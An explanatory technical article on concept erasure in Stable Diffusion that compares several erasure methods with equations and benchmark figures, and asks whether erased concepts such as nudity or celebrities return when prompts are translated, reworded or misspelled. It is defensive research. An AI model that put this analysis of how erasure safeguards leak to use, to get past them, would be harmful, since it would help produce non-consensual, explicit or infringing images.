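# Concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models when prompts are translated

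## How a prompt in any language steers an image model

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, changes a trained model so that it stops producing a target concept, which can be a person, an artist's style, a cartoon character, an object, or a kind of content such as nudity. The model before this change is called the original model. Developers nearly always specify the target concept in English, but users write prompts in many languages, so an erasure that works on "nudity" may not work on the German word "Nacktheit".

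The motives for erasure are mostly legal and ethical. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which documents a widely used open model, lists misuses that include impersonating people without their consent, sexual content that viewers have not agreed to see, gore, and copying copyrighted material. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) also cites users who put living artists' names into prompts to imitate their styles, and a copyright lawsuit against the makers of Stable Diffusion. Developers can instead filter the training images and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't fully remove the unwanted content. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train and still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version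 1.4. Erasure works on the finished model and takes far less computation.

Few studies have tested whether a concept stays erased when the prompt is translated. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested concept erasure on 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. Their tests included prompts in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. None of the ten earlier methods and benchmarks in their comparison had measured performance in languages other than English.

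### From prompt to picture

Their tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which follows the design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser turns noise into a compressed image step by step, and a decoder expands the compressed image into pixels. The denoiser has most of the parameters, about 860 million compared with 123 million in the text encoder, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

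A tokeniser first splits a prompt such as "a photo of Pikachu on a beach" into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rarer word is split into several. The encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, a limit that *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) contrasts with the higher limits of later models' encoders.

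The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. According to OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder were trained together to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption. Stable Diffusion's developers used the trained text encoder without changing its weights. It outputs one vector, or embedding, per token. Its self-attention layers make each embedding depend on the earlier tokens too, so "Pikachu" has a slightly different embedding after "a photo of" than after "ein Foto von".

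The denoiser takes in these embeddings through its cross-attention layers. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of token $j$. Each cross-attention layer has two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn every embedding into a key and a value:

$$k_j = W_K\,e_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,e_j.$$

A third matrix turns the image features at each position $i$ into a query, $q_i = W_Q\,\varphi_i$. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

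$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Loosely, the key determines where in the picture a token has influence and the value determines what it contributes there. Positions that are turning into a yellow animal put a large weight on the "Pikachu" token and receive its value.

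Generation starts from random noise. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the noise fills a compressed grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, about a fiftieth as many numbers as the pixels contain. In training, the developers added known noise to compressed images and taught the denoiser to predict that noise from the noisy image $z_t$, the step $t$ and the caption $c$. Training minimises the squared distance between the prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, and the true noise. To generate a picture, a sampling program repeatedly runs the denoiser and subtracts part of the predicted noise, then runs the decoder once. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the group that developed the model, reports evaluations with 50 denoising steps.

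The caption alone steers this process rather weakly, so practically every user adds classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers replace the caption with nothing some of the time (10% of the time in the last stage for Stable Diffusion 1.5), so that the same denoiser also learns to work without a prompt. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes the usual stand-in for "nothing", an empty string. At each generation step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one with the empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

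$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction, and a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates the prompt's effect but somewhat reduces variety. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with $w = \alpha - 1$.) The example code from CompVis sets $\alpha$ to 7.5. This matters for translated prompts and erased models because an embedding that carries only a trace of a concept changes the prediction slightly, and guidance multiplies that change by 7.5 at every step.

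The parts of the model after the text encoder receive only its embeddings, not the words of the prompt. If a Spanish and an English prompt produced identical embeddings, the same starting noise would give identical pictures. The effect of translation on an erased model therefore depends on how much the embeddings change and whether the erasure still acts on them.

### Why Spanish and German work at all

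Prompts in Spanish or German often work in Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to its model card, however, English is the model's only language, and its output is significantly worse for prompts in other languages. OpenAI also says that it did not purposefully train or evaluate CLIP in any language but English. There are at least three reasons why prompts in other languages often work anyway.

Shared spelling is one reason a prompt in another language can steer an image model. CLIP's tokeniser can encode any string because it can fall back on single bytes, and European languages share many word fragments with English. "Foto" is close to "photo", and the French "nudité" and Italian "nudità" begin with the same five letters as "nudity". Foreign words tend to break into more pieces, however, so the encoder has to assemble their meaning from fragments it has seldom processed in that order. *Language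 Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports that RoBERTa, an English language model, needs 2.59 tokens for an average Basque word, while a multilingual model needs 1.78.

Names are a different case because translators mostly leave them unchanged. "Una foto de Pikachu en la playa" spells "Pikachu" as the English prompt does, so the name produces the same tokens. The names of celebrities and painters also mostly stay the same, at least among languages written in the Latin alphabet. In Japanese, Pikachu is written ピカチュウ, which doesn't share those tokens. The word "nudity" is translated, becoming "desnudez" in Spanish and "Nacktheit" in German, and the encoder can link these to the English word only if it has learned the connection.

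A model trained on English text could have learned other languages from foreign text in its training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language detector over six text collections used to train "English" language models and found other languages in all of them. Foreign text made up less than 1% of each collection, but that still came to hundreds of millions of tokens in the largest ones, including C4, which its developers had filtered for English. In samples of the foreign text, they found some lines that paired a foreign word with its English translation. The amount of text in a language predicted how well RoBERTa handled that language better than the language's grammatical similarity to English did.

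These were language models, so applying the finding to CLIP is an analogy. It's plausible because OpenAI gathered much of CLIP's data from the web "in a mostly non-interventionist manner", and *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) warns that supposedly monolingual image models may contain CLIP components with multilingual training data. CLIP can also link languages through images, which a text-only model can't do. If one web page captions a picture of a dog "dog" and another captions a similar picture "perro", the training loss pulls both captions towards the same kind of image, and so towards each other, without any dictionary. However, the loss acts on a single summary vector per caption, while Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence of token embeddings, so agreement between two summaries doesn't guarantee agreement token by token.

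The denoiser's training data may also have included non-English captions. Its developers trained it mainly on the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection of roughly five billion captioned images, 2.3 billion of them with English captions (Schuhmann, 2022). But the model card lists 194,000 training steps on high-resolution images from LAION-5B as a whole, and mentions no language filter for that stage.

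Newer image models differ from Stable Diffusion 1.5 most in their text encoders, which limits how far results from that model carry over. *PaMuk-Bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as having two CLIP encoders plus T5, a text encoder from a language model, and PixArt-Sigma as having only T5. T5 replaces characters outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" marker. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that this happens often with some non-Latin scripts. Presumably for this reason, *PaMuk-Bench* spells Arabic and Hindi prompts in Latin letters for these two models.

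### Counting what comes back

To test an erased model, researchers generate many images from prompts that describe the target concept and run a detector on them. The target proportion is the share of images in which the detector finds the concept. Moon and colleagues used a dedicated classifier for NSFW content, a face detector for celebrities, and a general vision-language model for characters and styles. The vision-language model classified about 83% of images correctly in their checks, so the proportions for characters and styles have a fair amount of error.

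A low target proportion on translated prompts does not necessarily mean that the erasure worked, as the NSFW results show. The erased model here was made with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a fine-tuning method from Gandikota and colleagues.

| Share of images with NSFW content | English prompts | Translated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.647 | 0.322 |
| After ESD | 0.343 | 0.159 |
| Retention ratio | 0.53 | 0.49 |

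Even before any erasure, the original model responds less to translated prompts than to English ones, with the target proportion falling from 0.647 in English to 0.322 in translation. After ESD the proportion also falls by about half, from 0.343 to 0.159, so this drop is not evidence that the erasure works better in translation.

The retention ratio corrects for this by dividing the erased model's target proportion by the original model's, on the same prompts in the same language. A ratio of 0 means the concept never appears, and 1 means it appears as often as it did before erasure. For ESD, the ratio is 0.343 / 0.647 = 0.53 in English and 0.159 / 0.322 = 0.49 in translation. The erased model keeps about half of the original's NSFW output in both cases, so nearly all of the apparent improvement disappears. The language model that Moon and colleagues used for translation may have toned down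 some explicit wording, but the ratio also accounts for this because both image models received the same text.

The ratio is less reliable when the original model rarely draws the concept in some language, because the denominator is small and a few images can change the result considerably. The detector's false alarms add roughly the same amount to both proportions, which moves the ratio towards 1, especially where the concept is rare. The English figures also come from more prompts, about 10,000 per concept, while the translated figures come from a random 1,000 of those in each of five languages. A gap as small as that between 0.53 and 0.49 is not good evidence of a difference between languages.

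### Suppression and removal

A concept can be absent from a model's output because it was suppressed or because it was removed. Suppression stops a prompt from producing the concept but leaves the model able to draw it, while removal takes that ability away. The safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion is a clear example of suppression, because it inspects finished images and leaves the model unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues note that anyone with the code can switch the checker off, and they present their own method as permanently removing concepts from the model's weights.

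However, changing the weights may only block a concept without removing the model's ability to draw it. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed in both cases. An edit confined to $W_K$ and $W_V$ could therefore break the link between a word and a picture but leave intact most of what the model uses to draw the picture.

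Translating the prompt is a simple way to test whether erasure removed a model's ability to draw a concept or only suppressed it, but a negative result is ambiguous. If an erased model draws the target concept from a Spanish prompt, it still had the ability, and the erasure was at least partly suppression. If it doesn't, the ability may be gone, the erasure may also block the Spanish prompt, or the original model may never have responded to the Spanish words. Comparison with the original model can rule out only the last of these explanations.

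## Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning erasure continues training a finished model, with a new target for prompts that name the concept. It doesn't need the original training images, because the model can generate its own training material. The methods differ in what they train the model to produce in place of the concept and in which weights they change. Both choices should affect what the model produces from a translated prompt. The statements about translation below are predictions from the methods' equations.

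### Erased Stable Diffusion

In ESD, Gandikota and colleagues start with two copies of the denoiser, both with the original weights $\theta^*$. One copy stays frozen, and training changes the other's weights to $\theta$. The developer supplies only a short text $c$, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh".

The aim is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$:

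$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}.$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model generates image $x$, $P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)$ is the probability that the label $c$ fits that image, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. A diffusion model doesn't output these probabilities, but its noise predictions correspond to the gradients of their logarithms. Bayes' rule then turns the formula into a target that the frozen copy can compute:

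$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big].$$

As before, $z_t$ is the noisy compressed image at step $t$ and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance uses, but with a minus sign in front. Call it $\delta$. The original model's prediction for $c$ is the empty-prompt prediction plus $\delta$, while the target is the empty-prompt prediction minus $\eta\delta$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the new prediction and this target:

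$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,\,t}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\,\big\|^2.$$

In each training step, the copy under training partly generates an image from the prompt $c$, which gives $z_t$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with $c$ and once without. The training program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts $\theta$ to bring the prediction of the copy under training closer to it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, with one image per step and usually with $\eta = 1$.

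ESD therefore steers the model away from the concept instead of only making it ignore the word. With $\eta = 1$ the contribution of $c$ changes from $\delta$ to $-\delta$, and at a guidance strength of 7.5 it changes from $7.5\delta$ to $-7.5\delta$, if training leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged. A larger $\eta$ removes more of the concept but does more damage to others. In their tests $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of nudity and lowered recognition of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered recognition by 34%.

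ESD has two variants, which differ in the weights that training may change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoiser. ESD-u changes only the other layers, such as self-attention, which process the image and don't receive the prompt directly. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "Van Gogh" with ESD-x, his style disappeared mainly from images whose prompts named him. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which a model can generate even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

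Their results on sexual content support this choice. They used a benchmark in which many prompts contain no explicit term. In its sexual category, a pair of classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images as inappropriate. That fell to 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, both with $\eta = 3$.

### How far an English update reaches

The effect of ESD-x on a translated prompt depends on what a change learned at one embedding does to another. Take the value matrix $W_V$ and a training prompt that consists of a single token with embedding $e$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the value $W_V e$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda\, g\, e^{\top}$ from $W_V$. For a different embedding $e'$, such as that of a Spanish word, the updated matrix gives

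$$(W_V - \lambda\, g\, e^{\top})\,e' = W_V e' - \lambda\, g\,(e \cdot e').$$

At $e$ itself the change is $-\lambda\, g\,(e \cdot e)$. The change at the Spanish word is therefore the change at the English word multiplied by their overlap:

$$s = \frac{e \cdot e'}{e \cdot e}.$$

Identical embeddings give $s = 1$, and perpendicular ones give $s = 0$. If the two vectors have the same length, $s$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The same algebra applies to the key matrix $W_K$. ESD uses the same text in every step and does not change the text encoder, so $e$ stays fixed and the factor $s$ applies to the sum of all 1,000 updates as well as to each one.

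Actual training differs from this in several ways. A prompt has several tokens, and the update acts on any part of $e'$ that overlaps with any of their embeddings. ESD uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each entry of a matrix, so the proportion holds only approximately. Cross-attention also includes the query matrix $W_Q$, which is applied to image features rather than text. Embeddings can also overlap without sharing meaning. If all embeddings have a large part in common, an update will affect unrelated prompts in every language. The marker that opens every prompt is an extreme case, because no token comes before it and so its embedding is the same in all prompts.

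*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same algebra for edits that calculate the weight changes with a formula instead of training. In its analysis, for any prompt embedding, an edit for a single-token target shifts the output in a fixed direction by an amount that depends on a dot product.

How much overlap would be enough to erase a translation? Suppose the original model's response to the translated prompt contains the concept at strength $\rho$, so that its contribution is $\rho\delta$ where the English prompt gives $\delta$. ESD changes the English contribution by $-(1+\eta)\delta$. If a fraction $s$ of this change carries over, the translated prompt is left with

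$$\big[\rho - s\,(1+\eta)\big]\,\delta.$$

With $\eta = 1$, the concept disappears once $s$ reaches half of $\rho$. If a translation evokes the concept at 60% of the English strength, only 30% of the update would need to carry over to erase it. This calculation makes the strong simplification that the whole denoiser responds in proportion to its inputs, but it shows why overshooting could make ESD less dependent on exact wording.

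Erasure with ESD-x should carry over well when the translation keeps the same tokens, as with "Pikachu" or "Van Gogh", and less well when it changes them, as with "Nacktheit" or "desnudez". An English experiment by Gandikota and colleagues gives some support for partial transfer. They used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, including "Famous Tower in Paris", and prompted the models with "Eiffel Tower". The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average, a retention ratio of 0.48. Erasing one wording therefore removed about half of the tower images for another, although the descriptions shared some words with the test prompts.

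The same argument applies to ESD-u, with image features in place of text embeddings. The layers that ESD-u changes receive information about the prompt only through its effect on the developing image. If a German prompt begins to produce a nude figure, the image features should resemble those from the English training prompt, and the update should act on them. ESD-u should therefore depend less on the prompt's language than ESD-x does.

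ESD-u's effect shouldn't be entirely independent of language, however. If ESD-u changed the prediction by the same amount with and without a prompt, guidance would add this change once but multiply the prompt's own contribution by 7.5, so the concept could easily still appear in the image. To work well, ESD-u has to respond to the features that distinguish the prompted prediction from the unprompted one, and those features come from cross-attention layers that it leaves unchanged.

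### Concept ablation

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) use concept ablation (AC) to train the model to replace each target concept with an anchor concept, usually a broader category. "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat", "R2D2" becomes "robot", and a painter's style becomes painting in general.

To prepare the training data for Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them with the original model. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. This gives an image $x$ of an ordinary cat, the anchor prompt $c$ that produced it, and a target prompt $c^*$. After adding noise to the image, they train the model to make the same prediction for both prompts:

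$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,w_t\,\big\|\,\operatorname{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\big] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t)\,\big\|\,\Big].$$

The average is over images, prompt pairs, noise and steps, and $w_t$ weights the steps. The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that the anchor prediction is held fixed, so only the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" moves, towards the one for "cat". A second term trains the model on the ordinary cat images with their own prompts to preserve the anchor concept. Kumari and colleagues also tried pairing the target prompts with the cat images under the ordinary training loss, but this took longer and did somewhat worse.

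AC trains the model to match the anchor prediction itself, so it doesn't overshoot. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the predictions for the target concept and the anchor. In the same simplified calculation, a translated prompt keeps $(\rho - s)\,\delta$, so the update has to carry over twice as completely as for ESD with $\eta = 1$ to cancel the concept. For example, with $\rho = 0.6$ and $s = 0.4$, ESD would leave $-0.2\delta$ and AC would leave $+0.2\delta$, which guidance multiplies by 7.5. At the same overlap, AC should therefore let more of the concept through in translation than ESD does.

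AC's results also depend on which weights it changes. Kumari and colleagues compared changing three sets of weights: the key and value matrices, the token embeddings inside the text encoder, and the whole denoiser. Changing only the token embeddings erased the concept at least as well as changing the keys and values, but small spelling mistakes in the prompt brought it back, because a misspelled name breaks into different tokens whose embeddings weren't trained. A translated common noun also consists largely of other tokens, so changing only the embeddings should hardly affect it. Changing the keys and values was robust to those spelling mistakes, and the overlap argument applies to it directly. A name that translation leaves unchanged should stay erased, though the foreign words around it may alter its embedding.

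AC can also miss indirect routes to a concept because it trains the model on noisy images of the anchor, such as ordinary cats, rather than noisy images of the target, such as Grumpy Cat. If a translated prompt gets past the edited layers, it produces intermediate images of a kind that the fine-tuning didn't cover. Kumari and colleagues report that after they ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. When they trained on noisy images of the target instead, the method did slightly worse on specific characters and objects but could also remove some famous paintings. They used English prompts for this comparison, and whether training on target images would help with translated prompts is untested.

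### Receler

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *Receler* to handle reworded prompts. They argue that methods which change only keys and values are weak here, because erasing "car" may not carry over to "jeep", which also names a car. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small trainable network, an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers' parameters total 0.37% of the denoiser's. Each eraser adds a correction to the image features, which it receives after the cross-attention layer has combined them with the prompt. The loss is the same as ESD's.

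To limit side effects, the program creates a mask during training that marks the parts of the picture with the strongest attention to the concept's tokens. It penalises any correction outside the mask. For "car", this trains the eraser to change the car without changing the street.

The third component is adversarial training, in which the program searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and then trains against them. The search adjusts a set of free vectors, $e_{\text{Adv}}$, and appends them to the embedding of the concept, $e_c$. It looks for vectors that make the erased model predict the same noise as the original model does for the concept:

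$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, [e_c;\, e_{\text{Adv}}], t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, e_c, t)\,\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the original weights plus the erasers. The program alternates between improving these vectors and training the erasers to resist them. The vectors need not correspond to any real word.

Huang and colleagues tested each component by erasing ten common objects and prompting with descriptions that ChatGPT had reworded. The object appeared in 87.9% of images from the unedited model and in 39.4% after fine-tuning the whole model with the ESD loss. It appeared in 34.9% with the eraser alone, 26.3% with the eraser and the mask, and 17.6% with all three components.

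The same experiments give less support to their argument about keys and values. UCE, which computes new key and value matrices by formula, left the object in 42.4% of images, slightly more than the 39.9% for ESD with its authors' settings. Receler also did poorly on "automobile", the category that includes jeeps. After erasure, reworded prompts still produced an automobile in 62% of images.

Receler's main advantage for translated prompts is its position in the network. The eraser responds to the image features after cross-attention rather than comparing words, so a French prompt should trigger it if its features overlap with those that the English prompt produces. Adversarial training should widen the range of prompts it covers. But the vectors from the search always appear next to the English embedding $e_c$, so training never includes a prompt that evokes the concept without the English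 word, as "Nacktheit" does. Receler's erasure should therefore weaken less under translation than that of ESD-x or AC, but it may fail for words that affect the features differently from the English term.

### Selective Amnesia

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) adapts techniques from continual learning, which studies how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. Its training objective has three parts. The first trains the model to produce substitute images for the prompts it should forget, either random noise or acceptable pictures chosen by the developer. The second, called replay, retrains the model on its own images for prompts it should keep. The third is a penalty, $F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$, for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its original value $\theta_i^*$. The factor $F_i$, from the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output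 depends on that weight.

If the developer writes all the prompts in English, this objective includes no translated prompts. Changes to the weights that process text should still carry over to translated prompts where their representations overlap with the English ones, as with the other methods. The penalty might also protect other languages poorly. A weight that matters mainly for Portuguese prompts has a small $F_i$ when the sample images come from English ones, so training can change it with little penalty. That would damage Portuguese output in general, including images unrelated to the target.

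### Later comparisons

The original papers used different concepts, prompts and detectors, so their results are hard to compare. Moon and colleagues later ran all four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 33 concepts. Besides the target proportion, they measured how well each model could still draw related things after the erasure. For every target, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP and generated ten images of each. The scores below are for English prompts and are averaged over their four categories.

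| | Target proportion | Related concepts drawn correctly | Computing time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.649 | 0.592 | none |
| Concept ablation | 0.301 | 0.528 | 37 minutes |
| ESD | 0.143 | 0.260 | 106 minutes |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.173 | 0.131 | about 500 hours |
| Receler | 0.086 | 0.316 | 100 minutes |

On average, Receler erases concepts most thoroughly, while concept ablation does the least damage but also erases the least. Results vary widely by kind of concept. Concept ablation reduced the score for celebrities from 0.628 to 0.022, but for NSFW content only from 0.647 to 0.438. Even Receler left NSFW content at 0.272, so any test with translated NSFW prompts starts from a model in which erasure is already incomplete in English.

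Erasing one concept can also damage related ones. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, the share of "banana" prompts that produced a banana fell from 0.8 to 0.2 with ESD and to 0.1 with Receler. These figures are rough because they come from only ten images per word, and the link between bananas and Pikachu could be due to colour in the images as easily as to the text embeddings. Still, an update that affects "banana" could plausibly affect a Spanish description of Pikachu. After Selective Amnesia, the model draws so few of the related concepts correctly that a low target proportion on translated prompts could reflect general damage rather than erasure.

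Repeated erasure makes this problem worse. Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and also tested 100 they had not erased. Recognition of the celebrities they had not erased fell from 70.6% to 12.9% with ESD, and to zero with concept ablation. Any test of translated prompts on such a model would need to include people who were not erased.

In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) find that existing erasure methods work markedly less well on fast versions of the newer models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generate an image in one to four steps. On FLUX Schnell, every earlier method they tested left unsafe content in at least 16.1% of images, compared with 4.6% for their own adaptation of ESD. They describe the ESD loss as a central building block of later fine-tuning methods. One likely cause of the weaker results is that developers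 build guidance into the weights of these fast models, which distorts the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions that ESD relies on. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also use a transformer in which text and image pass through the same attention layers, so the division between ESD-x and ESD-u, and the predictions about language that depend on it, don't carry over directly.

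## Erasing a concept by solving for new weights

Closed-form editing changes only the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and calculates the new ones directly from the embeddings of a few words. This takes seconds, whereas fine-tuning is slow because it runs the denoiser repeatedly. Closed-form editing is also the easiest kind of erasure to analyse for translated prompts, since one formula gives its effect on any embedding.

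### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe the method that several later ones extend, Unified Concept Editing (UCE). The developer makes two lists. The first, $E$, holds the embedding $\mathbf{c}_i$ of each concept to edit, paired with the embedding $\mathbf{c}_i^*$ of an anchor. "Kelly McKernan", the name of a living artist, gets the anchor "art", while "nudity" gets the empty prompt. The second list, $P$, holds the embeddings $\mathbf{p}_j$ of concepts to preserve, such as other artists. (Bold letters stand for embeddings here, so the bold $\mathbf{t}$ below is a translated word and not a denoising step.)

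For every key or value matrix $W^{\text{old}}$, UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E}\big\|W\mathbf{c}_i - W^{\text{old}}\mathbf{c}_i^*\big\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \in P}\big\|W\mathbf{p}_j - W^{\text{old}}\mathbf{p}_j\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|W - W^{\text{old}}\big\|^2.$$

The first sum is small when the new matrix maps each target to the old matrix's output for its anchor. The second is small when the preserved concepts keep their original keys and values. The last term penalises changes to the weights, measured as the sum of squared changes across all entries.

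The main formula in the UCE paper has only the two sums. Solving it requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible if the lists contain fewer independent embeddings than an embedding has entries. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one artificial "preserved concept" along each axis of the embedding space. With weight $\lambda$, these additions have the same effect as the penalty above. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) include the penalty explicitly in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and set its weight to 0.1.

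Because every term is a square, the minimum lies where the derivative is zero, and that equation has an exact solution:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{i}\mathbf{c}_i^*\mathbf{c}_i^{\top} + \sum_{j}\mathbf{p}_j\mathbf{p}_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_{i}\mathbf{c}_i\mathbf{c}_i^{\top} + \sum_{j}\mathbf{p}_j\mathbf{p}_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Each product such as $\mathbf{c}_i\mathbf{c}_i^{\top}$ is a square table of the embedding's entries multiplied with one another, which records the embedding's direction. The right-hand bracket adds up these tables for all edited and preserved concepts. The left-hand bracket is the same except that it pairs each target with its anchor. If every anchor equaled its target, the brackets would cancel and $W$ would equal $W^{\text{old}}$. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the penalty and keeps the weights as they were in directions that no edited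 or preserved concept uses.

The two brackets contain only embeddings, not image features or weights, so their product $M$ is the same for every layer, and $W = W^{\text{old}}M$. UCE is therefore equivalent to multiplying every text embedding by $M$ before applying the original matrices. It is fast because the program only has to encode some words, invert one matrix and do a few multiplications, without generating any images. Gong and colleagues timed it at 1.2 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 3,720 seconds for ESD. The edit changes 2.23% of the denoiser's parameters.

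In English, UCE works well on objects. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, without listing any concepts to preserve. On average, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images, down from 78.2%, while its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 80%. With ESD-u, these figures were 12.6% and 63.2%. UCE did less well on nudity. On a set of mostly indirect prompts, it reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

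### A translated word in three dimensions

The numbers in this example are invented. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show what happens to a translation. Suppose one row of a value matrix, $\mathbf{r} = (1, 0, 0.5)$, measures a single visual feature of the target concept. The feature's score for a word is the dot product of $\mathbf{r}$ with the word's embedding.

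The English target word has the embedding $\mathbf{c} = (1, 0, 0)$ and its translation has $\mathbf{t} = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Both score 1, so the original model draws the feature equally strongly for either word. The developer wants to preserve a concept with embedding $\mathbf{p} = (0, 1, 0)$. They set the edited score to 0 and use a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$.

If the edit set contains only the English word, the formula shrinks the first entry of the row from 1 to $0.1/1.1$ and leaves the others alone. The new row is about $(0.09, 0, 0.5)$. The English word now scores 0.09, but the translation scores

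$$0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.45.$$

If the edit set contains both words, the row becomes about $(0.059, 0, 0.029)$ and both words score 0.06. The preserved concept scores 0 throughout. But suppose an unrelated word, $\mathbf{q} = (0, 0, 1)$, relies on the same feature at a strength of 0.5.

| Illustration | English target | Translation | Unrelated word $\mathbf{q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
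| Before editing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Edit English only | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Edit both | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Edit both, also preserve $\mathbf{q}$ | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The edit affects the translation only through the directions that the translation shares with the edited word. Here they share only the first direction, with an overlap of 0.6. A weaker penalty would not help much. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the English score falls to 0, but the translation keeps a score of 0.4, all of it from the third direction. Concept ablation, which also uses the anchor as its target, leaves the same remainder, $\rho - s$ (here $\rho = 1$ and $s = 0.6$).

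The list of preserved concepts changes which overlaps count. Write $B$ for the preserved part of the right-hand bracket, $\sum_j \mathbf{p}_j\mathbf{p}_j^{\top} + \lambda I$. For a single target, it follows from the solution that the change at the translation is the change at the English word multiplied by

$$s_P = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top}B^{-1}\mathbf{t}}{\mathbf{c}^{\top}B^{-1}\mathbf{c}}.$$

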